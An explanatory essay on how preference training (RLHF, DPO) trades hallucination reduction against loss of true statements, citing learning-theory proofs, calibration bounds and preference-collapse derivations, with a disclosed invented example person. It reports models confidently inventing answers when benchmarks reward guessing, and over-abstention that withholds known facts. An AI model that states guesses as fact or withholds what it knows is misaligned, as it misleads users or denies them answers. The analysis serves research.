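# Trade-offs between reducing hallucinations and preserving the range of knowledge in RLHF-tuned models

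## What hallucination, abstention and preference training are

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of human writing. Much of what it states is true, but some is false and reads just as smoothly. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call this a hallucination. Developers try to reduce hallucinations partly by training models on human judgements of their answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does help. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early model trained this way, starting from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that on tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

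But a model can also avoid falsehoods by saying less, which removes true statements along with false ones. A model's range of knowledge is the set of true or defensible claims it will state. This excludes facts that are stored in the model and recoverable with the right prompt but never reach a user.

### Right, wrong or no answer

Marta Velin, a person invented for this example, taught school in a remote farming district in the 1870s, led a tenants' protest against a rent rise, and wrote hymns. A local history and a few web pages mention her. If a user asks a language model for her year of birth, the model can give the right year, give a wrong one, or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

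A model may give a wrong date even when the user has allowed it to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if one appeared rarely or never in a model's training data, the model cannot infer it from anything else, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

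*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, from a flat "I don't know" to a reply that disclaims knowledge and then guesses. The survey also counts refusals on grounds of harm, but these have little to do with hallucination, since a model that won't explain how to build a bomb may have the information. Velin is concerned with models that decline because they lack the answer, or because training has taught them to respond as if they lacked it.

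Whether a model should abstain depends on how the test is scored. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. If the model has a 20 percent chance of guessing Velin's year, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and abstaining scores zero, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is largely why hallucinations persist in finished models. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages 0.2 minus 0.8, or −0.6, and guessing is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds one half.

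Developers now publish scores of the second type. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 classifies each answer on a closed-book test across 41 topics as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and subtracts the number of incorrect answers from the number of correct ones to get a net score. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was almost the same. Two models can therefore look equally factual by net score even though one gives many more answers, both right and wrong.

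Two smaller models in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) differ much more sharply. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and left about half the questions unanswered. Losing two points of correct answers to remove 49 points of errors looks like a very good trade-off. However, the two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the figures don't isolate the effect of abstention. An error rate alone also isn't enough to judge a trade-off because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors.

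The useful pair of numbers is the error rate together with the answer rate, the share of questions that a model answers at all.

### How preference training works

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to predict text and has absorbed whatever its sources contain, including misconceptions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to be aware of the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Later training therefore has to select from what the base model has absorbed, and it can discard too much.

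In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a model on facts it has not already absorbed can make it hallucinate more. One plausible explanation is that a model trained to imitate a confident, correct biography of Velin, without already knowing the facts in it, learns to sound confident without learning the facts.

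The developer then collects preferences. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an annotator, someone the developer pays or invites to judge outputs, picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces that let annotators mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, although developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. Lambert also notes that the winning answer need only be better than the alternatives. Suppose one biography of Velin gets her year of birth wrong and another gets both the year and the country wrong. The annotator should choose the first, and the training data will then contain a biography with the wrong birth year as the preferred answer.

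González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators may rate an honest "I don't know" below a fluent invention, in which case the model learns to make something up. Annotators who check the claims, or who are instructed to put truth first, would favour the honest answer. González Barman and colleagues report that InstructGPT's annotators were at first told to rank helpfulness above truthfulness, but that the final evaluations reversed this priority. RLHF can therefore teach a model either to guess or to abstain, depending on what the annotators reward.

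The developer next fits a reward model to these choices. This is a second model, which predicts how much annotators would like a given answer and expresses the prediction as a number, r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the scores of two answers A and B into the probability that an annotator prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is about 73 percent, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The formula has no term for truth, so a reward model can favour true answers only to the extent that the annotators' choices did.

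In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model from before this stage, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles what annotators saw, so a model that moves too far from the reference can get high scores for bad answers. Second, the penalty keeps answers varied by preventing the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring one.

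Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which replaces the last two stages and needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each comparison raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The adjustment is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. β plays the same role as before, and everything DPO learns about which answers are better still comes from the annotators' choices.

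### Judges that are not people

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. Laboratories also use AI models as judges, though Lambert notes that nobody outside the laboratories knows the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models. Anthropic still uses crowd workers for what it calls "preference selection". When training GPT-5, OpenAI used an automatic score for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as a reward signal. It also gave one version of the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

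The newer tool for factual accuracy is an automatic fact-checker. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) uses one that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and counts how many the evidence supports. The share of claims that are true is the answer's factual precision. The other Chen group, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, has a model compare the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and gives a reward of one if the model finds no contradiction and zero otherwise. Both designs soon became standard baselines, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) tests its own method against them.

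The two methods can give different results for someone like Velin. Suppose a model outputs the correct claim that she wrote hymns, and the only source is a printed local history that no search will find. A checker that counts supported claims treats this as a failure, while one that looks for contradictions accepts it, along with any invention about her that no web page contradicts. Automatic checking replaces the annotator's opinion with a rule about evidence, but somebody still has to choose the rule and the documents.

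### Four ways to lose true statements

Training that stops the model from stating anything false about Marta Velin may also stop it from stating true things about her.

The model may now answer "I don't know" when asked for a person's year of birth, which it used to give correctly. The answer rate measures this loss if the test also shows how many of the missing answers would have been right. Chen and colleagues at Washington check this by asking questions both with permission to say "I don't know" and with an instruction to make a best guess. If the model gives the right year only when told to guess, it still holds the fact but has become less likely to state it.

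A model trained to hallucinate less may give fewer details. When asked who Velin was, the model gave twelve claims before training, nine of them true, for a factual precision of 75 percent. After training, it gives four claims, all true, so precision rises to 100 percent but five true claims are lost. Chen and colleagues at Meta explain that training tends to have this effect when precision is the only reward, because an answer with one correct fact scores as well as an answer with fifty and is far easier to get entirely right. They therefore count correct claims rather than measure length, since invented claims also make an answer longer. This count can still mislead, because correct claims may not answer the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then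 listed many correct facts about immigration law.

A preference-trained model may always give the same valid answer. Velin was known for her school, the protest and her hymns, so any of the three is a correct answer to the question of what she was known for. A base model sampled a hundred times might give a mixture, but after preference training it might mention the school every time. The model still answers every question correctly, so a test that takes one answer per question will miss the change. To detect it, researchers have to sample repeatedly and measure how varied the claims or valid answers are, a property known as epistemic diversity.

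The model may also drop what one community knows. For example, the tenants' descendants might hold that Velin planned the protest, while the landowner's published history mentions her only as the village teacher. Annotators who know the published version will tend to mark the descendants' version down as unsupported. Ouyang and colleagues mention a related effect, that efforts to make models less toxic can reduce their ability to model text from under-represented groups. An ordinary answer key is little help in measuring this loss, because whoever wrote it has already picked a version. Researchers need to find out what members of different communities hold to be true and check whose claims still appear in the model's output.

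These four losses can occur independently. A model can answer every question at length but give every user the same answer. It can abstain more often on short questions while its long answers stay as detailed as before. A developer who adds a reward for detail may fix the shortened biography but not help with the tenants' account of the protest.

All four raise the question of how many true statements training removes along with the false ones, and who decides which are which. For Velin's year of birth, researchers can check each answer against a parish register and compare the number of correct years lost with the number of wrong years avoided. There may be no such record of her part in the protest, and the count then depends on whose judgement went into the reward. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people",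 mostly their annotators and themselves.

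## Proofs that avoiding all error can cost breadth

Since 2024, computer scientists have proved answers to several mathematical versions of the question of whether a model could stop stating falsehoods without losing any true statements. Most of their proofs leave out annotators and reward models, and concern what any learner could achieve from correct examples alone, even with unlimited computing power.

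### Generating from examples alone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a learner. Both know a list, possibly infinite, of candidate sets. The members can be sentences, numbers or anything else that can be written down. The adversary secretly picks one set and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner must output a member that hasn't been revealed yet, and it is never told whether it was right. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is an unrevealed member of the chosen set. For language models, the chosen set stands for everything that is correct to say, and an output outside it is a hallucination.

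In an older version of the game, which Mark Gold introduced in 1967, the learner must name the true set. Gold proved that this is impossible in general. Dana Angluin later worked out exactly which lists allow it, and few interesting ones do. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list whose candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, provided each candidate is infinite.

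Generation is easier because the learner doesn't have to identify the true set. Suppose the candidates are sequences of evenly spaced numbers, and the learner has seen 10 and 14. Whatever the true spacing is, 18, 22 and 26 must belong, so the learner can keep adding four forever without an error. But if the true set is every whole number from 10 upward, a learner that only adds four leaves out three quarters of it.

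The general algorithm has the same weakness. It builds a chain of candidate sets that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from the smallest it has found so far. Once the true set is in the chain, any smaller set contains only valid outputs, but the algorithm can keep switching to smaller sets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse, in which an image generator produces only a few kinds of picture. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid it.

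### The integer example

Suppose the true set is either all the integers or all the integers from some lower bound upward, and the learner has seen 5, 9 and 12. If the bound is 5 and the learner outputs 4, it makes an error. A learner that must never err therefore can't output anything below the lowest number it has seen. If the true set is all the integers, this rules out every valid number below 5. Seeing −100 would extend the learner's range only down to −100, and after any finite number of examples, infinitely many valid numbers would still lie below the lowest one seen.

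Allowing the learner some early mistakes doesn't solve the problem. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved this in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, using the same list of sets. Their adversary reveals 0, 1, 2, …, as if the bound were 0. The learner must eventually give up all but finitely many of the negative numbers, because otherwise it would keep making errors forever if the bound really were 0. The adversary then reveals −1 and counts upward again until the learner has settled for a bound of −1, then reveals −2, and so on. The adversary ends up revealing every integer, so the true set is all the integers, but the learner has repeatedly confined itself to numbers above some bound, with finitely many exceptions.

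This holds even though Charikar and Pabbaraju count everything the learner has already seen or output towards its total. Even a randomized method can't guarantee success with a probability above one half.

The result is very different for another list of possible truths. If the true set is either all the integers or all the integers except one, the learner can ignore the examples and output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. It reaches every integer and makes at most one mistake, so allowing a single error is enough for complete breadth. In the lower-bound case, a learner that wrongly guesses that the true set is all the integers goes on making errors forever. The number of errors that breadth requires depends on how the possible truths overlap, and nobody has a list of possible truths for human knowledge.

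### The theorem for language models

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, moved the problem closer to machine learning by drawing the examples at random from the true set, K. Write Sₙ for the first n examples and Gₙ for the model trained on them. The range of Gₙ is everything that it outputs with a probability above zero. They require two things as n grows:

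$$\text{consistency: } \Pr[\text{range}(G_n) \subseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

$$\text{breadth: } \Pr[\text{range}(G_n) \supseteq K \setminus S_n] \to 1$$

A model is consistent if it can output only valid strings that were not in its training examples, and it has breadth if it can output all of those strings. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no model in a large class can achieve both when the list of candidates is too hard to identify in Gold's game. Consistency alone is always achievable, and the probability of failure can decrease exponentially with the number of examples.

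The class consists of models for which a program can decide whether a given string is in their range. Every model that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a finite amount of computation for each, belongs to it. That includes today's language models, even when they can use tools such as a code interpreter. The proof is by contradiction. If a model had both properties, its range would match the unseen part of the true set. An algorithm could then test strings against that range to identify the true set among the candidates, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible. For particular lists, such as the integers with an unknown lower bound, Charikar and Pabbaraju's proof covers every possible generator, even those outside this class.

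The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because its definitions count any nonzero probability, however small. A model fails at consistency if it would produce any false string even once in a trillion attempts, and it counts as able to state a fact that it would produce just as rarely. A model could therefore fall short of the theorem's ideal and still almost always be right on everything people ask.

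Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that negative examples remove the obstacle for every list that can be numbered. In this version, the learner sees every possible string, each labeled as inside or outside the true set. It picks the earliest candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true one, and a label eventually contradicts each of them. In the integer example, the learner can start by assuming that the set is all the integers. If there is a bound, a label will eventually show that some number is outside the set, and the learner can revise. If no such label ever appears, the assumption was right.

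They take this as theoretical evidence that human feedback after the initial training can reduce hallucinations while limiting mode collapse. The result is suggestive, but the proof assumes labels that are always correct and eventually cover every string. An annotator who prefers one biography of Marta Velin to another doesn't label either one as true. Information about what is false can lift the limit, but the theorem doesn't address whether preference comparisons provide enough of it.

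### How much breadth, and where

A model fails the standard of complete breadth if it misses a single valid string, so later work measures how much of the true set a learner produces. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes two such measures. The simpler one ranks all the strings by frequency or importance and takes the share of the top n that the learner ever outputs, as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei had already proved that one learner can always guarantee a share of one half and still eventually stop making errors. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal the other half before the learner outputs it.

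This is compatible with the integer example. At every moment the learner is missing infinitely many numbers, but the adversary has to keep revealing lower ones, and the learner can then fill in the numbers the adversary skipped. Because the game never ends, the learner eventually produces the numbers it would have missed if the examples had stopped.

A learner can achieve a good share overall but still do badly in a large region. Kleinberg and Wei use a stricter measure that accounts for this. They place the strings on a line or in a space with several dimensions, as language models do when they represent text as lists of numbers, and measure the learner's share in the large region where it does worst. For some lists of possible sets, every learner that eventually stops making errors can be forced down to a share of zero by this measure, even on a line. In two or more dimensions, there may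 also be no best learner, because doing as well as possible if one set is the true one may mean doing worse if another is. The designer then has to decide which sets to favour.

Kleinberg and Wei give neglected topics and styles as examples of such holes. The tenants' account of Velin's protest could be another. If a model's output covers most of what is true about the 1870s but almost nothing that tenant families hold to be true, the gap will barely change a single average.

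### When a few errors buy breadth

An endless game also lets the learner take any amount of time to output a given string. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) rank the strings from most to least plausible and give each a deadline. A string counts towards breadth only if the learner outputs it in time. With this change, learners that eventually stop making errors are no longer guaranteed a breadth of one half. For some lists of candidates, their guaranteed breadth falls to zero, however late the deadlines are.

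The proof again uses nested sets, but now each is a vanishing share of the largest. For a very long time, the adversary reveals only examples that fit a small set, so the learner has to treat that set as the truth. By the time the adversary moves on to a larger set, the deadlines for most of the valid strings have passed.

Ganju and colleagues then let the learner keep making errors forever, as long as the share of its outputs that are wrong shrinks towards zero. This restores the guarantee of one half if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank, but not if they grow only linearly.

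They also worked out how many errors the learner needs. Suppose the string ranked i is due by step i², so that the tenth string is due by step 100. An error rate that shrinks faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of steps so far, leaves guaranteed breadth at zero. Any rate that shrinks more slowly, but still goes to zero, is enough to guarantee breadth of one half. After a million steps, 1/√t is one in a thousand, so the threshold is on the order of a thousand errors.

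Their algorithm mostly copies a cautious learner. Occasionally, it instead picks a candidate set at random from a growing list and outputs the next unused string from that set. Many of these guesses are wrong, but once the true set has joined the list, a small but steady number are right and arrive before their deadlines.

Ganju and colleagues conclude that hallucination has a basic role in exploration, which is true in their game because every output counts as an assertion. A real model can label an output as a guess, which gives the user a possible fact without presenting it as established. Their result is therefore better evidence for letting models offer uncertain claims than for letting them state falsehoods confidently.

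Allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) constructed a collection of sets from which a learner can generate without lasting errors, but only with zero breadth, and proved that no amount of hallucination raises the breadth. For other collections, they fixed a minimum error rate and a maximum breadth independently of each other, so a learner can't get below the minimum by saying less or exceed the maximum by making more errors. These collections are uncountable, which puts them even further from practice than the earlier ones, but they rule out any general law that more error means more breadth.

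Panigrahi and colleagues also point out that a low error rate can be misleading. A learner that is allowed to repeat itself can output a few correct strings over and over, which keeps its error rate low even if most of the different strings it has produced are wrong. Similarly, if a language model repeated one safe fact about Velin in every biography, its share of false claims could fall without its other claims becoming more reliable.

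### Rare facts and calibration

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a figure for how often a model trained on a finite amount of text will be wrong, a question the results so far barely address. Kalai and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak form of calibration for language models. They consider all the answers to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. The miscalibration, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces these answers and how often they occur in the training distribution. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling those probabilities would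 improve the model's predictions.

Now consider facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. Let s be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data, N the number of training examples, and m the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

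For birthdays, m is 364. If 20 percent of the examples are one-offs, N is a billion and δ is zero, the model must answer wrongly at least 18.9 percent of the time. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to 7.7 percent because the third term is much larger. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s.

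The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many never appeared. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings and 20 are of species seen only once, about one in five of the next sightings will probably be of a new species. Similarly, if many birthdays appear only once in a model's training text, the model will face many questions about birthdays that never appeared there. It may well have memorized the birthdays that appeared once. But a calibrated model will answer questions about the missing ones about as often as its training text does, and almost all of those answers will be wrong.

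Kalai and colleagues also show that, up to small correction terms, a model's error rate when it writes statements is at least twice its error rate when it sorts valid statements from errors. The sorting test uses the probabilities the model assigns to an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If nothing in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the model can't sort them and so can't reliably write true ones.

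A finished product can still avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Their bound implies that such a program would be badly calibrated, but calibration in this sense is a by-product of learning to predict text, and later training can weaken it. They reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The bound therefore applies to base models, and preference training can still reduce errors by getting models to abstain.

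### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models still invent birthdays when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that score a blank no better than a wrong answer. On such a test, a model that always guesses will rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, and its instructions may lead the grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Access to a search engine doesn't change the incentive, since guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

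Their remedy is to put a confidence target, t, into the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, 0.75 means three, and 0.9 means nine. If the target is stated, one model can be best at every setting, because it can adjust how readily it answers. If it is not, a model that suits a strict test will do badly on a lenient one.

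The confidence target also determines how many correct answers a model should give up. Suppose a model is 80 percent sure of its answer to each of a hundred questions, and 80 of those answers are correct. With a target of 0.75, it should answer every question and make 20 errors. With a target of 0.9, it should abstain on all of them, which avoids the 20 errors but loses the 80 correct answers. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of an error, but that this harm varies too much between uses for that to be practical. They therefore accept somewhat arbitrary targets, as long as everyone can see them.

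The mathematics of the incentive is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that the incentive explains why finished models hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues support that explanation with a survey of benchmarks and did not train models under different scoring rules. Developers can also resist the incentive, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often abstains. Other researchers have since trained models with rewards that penalize wrong answers, which tests the idea more directly.

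### What carries over to preference training

Preference training starts from an existing model, and many of that model's errors have nothing to do with the limits in these proofs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spells out the word and reliably finds the one D. That improvement removed errors without making any true statement unavailable. A model that has absorbed both a misconception and its correction can likewise drop the misconception without losing any true knowledge. The theorems show that perfection is impossible on certain lists of possible truths, but an ordinary model is so far from perfect that it may be able to gain both accuracy and range.

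Even where the calibration bound applies, a model that has learned nothing about a person's birthday loses almost no correct answers by abstaining. It loses more when it has learned the fact but abstains, either because its confidence is low or because it has learned to decline even when its confidence is high. How often training produces such cases depends on how well the model can distinguish what it has learned from what it hasn't, and on what the reward favours. Proofs about learning from correct examples can't determine either of these factors.

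## How preference training favours the majority's answer

When annotators disagree, the standard training objective favours a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time, rather than one that gives each answer about as often as annotators prefer it. This follows from a few lines of algebra, and it holds even if the reward model predicts the annotators' choices perfectly.

### The derivation

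Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and a share p of annotators prefer A. If the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the Bradley–Terry formula must give the probability p. Solving it for the scores gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 80 percent of annotators prefer A, the gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. If 55 percent do, it is about 0.20.

Now write π(y) for the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. For a single prompt, the training objective is

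$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

Consider shifting a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such shift can raise the objective, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer:

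$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = \text{constant}$$

Rearranging gives the best possible model, with Z as the number that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which contains a short version of this proof, describes the result as the original model "exponentially tilted" by the reward. Dividing the expression for A by the one for B removes Z, and substituting the score gap turns the exponential into a power:

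$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove an equivalent formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The formula covers both RLHF and DPO because the two methods have the same optimum. The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1, so the exponent is normally between 10 and 100.

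If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A this often:

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

One way to understand the middle column is to imagine ten annotators picked at random. When β is 0.1, the odds of A against B equal the probability that all ten would choose A divided by the probability that all ten would choose B. For an 80/20 split, that is about a million to one.

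### A true claim that few annotators can check

Suppose two biographies of Marta Velin are identical except that one mentions her hymns, which only a printed local history records. Of a hundred annotators, ten have read the history and choose the biography with the hymns. The other ninety can't check the claim. Sixty of them suspect it is made up and choose the biography without it, and thirty choose the one with it. The annotators therefore prefer the biography without the hymns by 60 to 40. If half of the model's biographies mentioned the hymns before preference training, then at β = 0.1 about 1.7 percent will mention them afterwards.

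If the hymns had been invented, nobody could have recognized them from the history. All hundred annotators would then split two to one against the claim, and it would appear in about 0.1 percent of biographies. Training therefore penalizes the false claim more than the true one, but it removes nearly all of both.

An unfamiliar claim will probably also be rare in the reference model's answers, which makes it even rarer after training. If only one biography in ten mentioned the hymns before training, about one in 520 would mention them afterwards.

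A small change in the mix of annotators can reverse the result. If 25 of the hundred had read the local history, and the rest still split two to one against the claim, the vote would be tied and the claim would stay in half of the biographies. If 40 had read it, the claim would stay in 98 percent.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They show that it can happen even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so better reward models alone can't prevent it.

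Setting β to 1 reproduces the annotators' split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Suppose the reference model gives A 99 percent of the time and 80 percent of annotators prefer B. The trained model still gives A about 96 percent of the time with β at 1, but almost always gives B with β at 0.1. Lowering β therefore counteracts the reference model's bias but exaggerates the majority's preference.

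Xiao and colleagues examined how lopsided reference models are by generating pairs of responses with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the reference model assigned one response an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is responsible, since a response's probability shrinks with every added token. But this evidence is about particular strings of text, and a model can express the same claim in thousands of ways. Two claims may therefore be about equally common even when two sentences stating them have very different probabilities.

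Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over different answers. In theory, the trained model then reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. In practice, without a reference model to keep the text natural, OPT-1.3B produced text with a perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. A modified version keeps the KL penalty for text to which the reference model assigns a low probability. Xiao and colleagues report that this version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. However, in the comparison behind the Llama-2-7B figure, the model's output also became less varied overall, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

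### Small gaps and ties

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that narrow output is often the correct solution to the training objective, so even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would not prevent it. They calculate that if two answers start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common.

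When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel, and the odds between them stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. An automatic fact-checker that gives every fully supported answer the same reward therefore preserves the reference model's odds between those answers. Suppose the reference model mentions Velin's school fifteen times as often as her hymns. A perfect fact-checker that gave both answers full marks would remove the annotators' bias against the unfamiliar claim about her hymns, but the model would still mention the school fifteen times as often.

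GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to make all good answers equally probable. They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With the adjusted reward, the model gave both numbers almost equally often in many runs.

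Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes models to favour the majority's answer. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes this to maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts. Xiao and colleagues' analysis partly supports the second account, since without the penalty even a 51/49 split leads the model to give the majority's answer every time. At the usual values of β, the penalty reduces the majority's advantage only slightly.

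*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that every answer the reference model might give keeps a probability above zero. By this standard, as by Kalavasis and colleagues' definition of breadth, a claim that appears in only one biography in a million would count as preserved.

Changing the type of penalty might also help. Xiao and colleagues prove that a broad family of alternatives to the KL divergence leaves the reference model's bias in place, and GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the divergence doesn't reliably preserve variety. However, Li et al. (2026) report in *The Choice of Divergence* that a well-chosen divergence makes reasoning models' outputs more diverse. These findings are compatible because a different penalty can reduce the narrowing without eliminating it.

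### Separating variety from loyalty to the reference model

The KL penalty combines two incentives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes the identity that makes this visible:

$$-\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The entropy, H(π), favours varied answers, while the other term favours answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. Standard training multiplies both by β, so a developer can't give more weight to variety without also giving more weight to the reference model's probable answers.

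Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy term a separate coefficient, α. The optimal odds become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Setting α equal to β gives the standard result. With α at 1 and equal reference odds, the model gives each answer exactly as often as annotators prefer it. However, Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at high values of α and that intermediate settings worked best. With one setting they illustrate, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the formula turns a 55/45 split into 73/27, much milder than 88/12, but it still turns an 80/20 split into 99.9/0.1.

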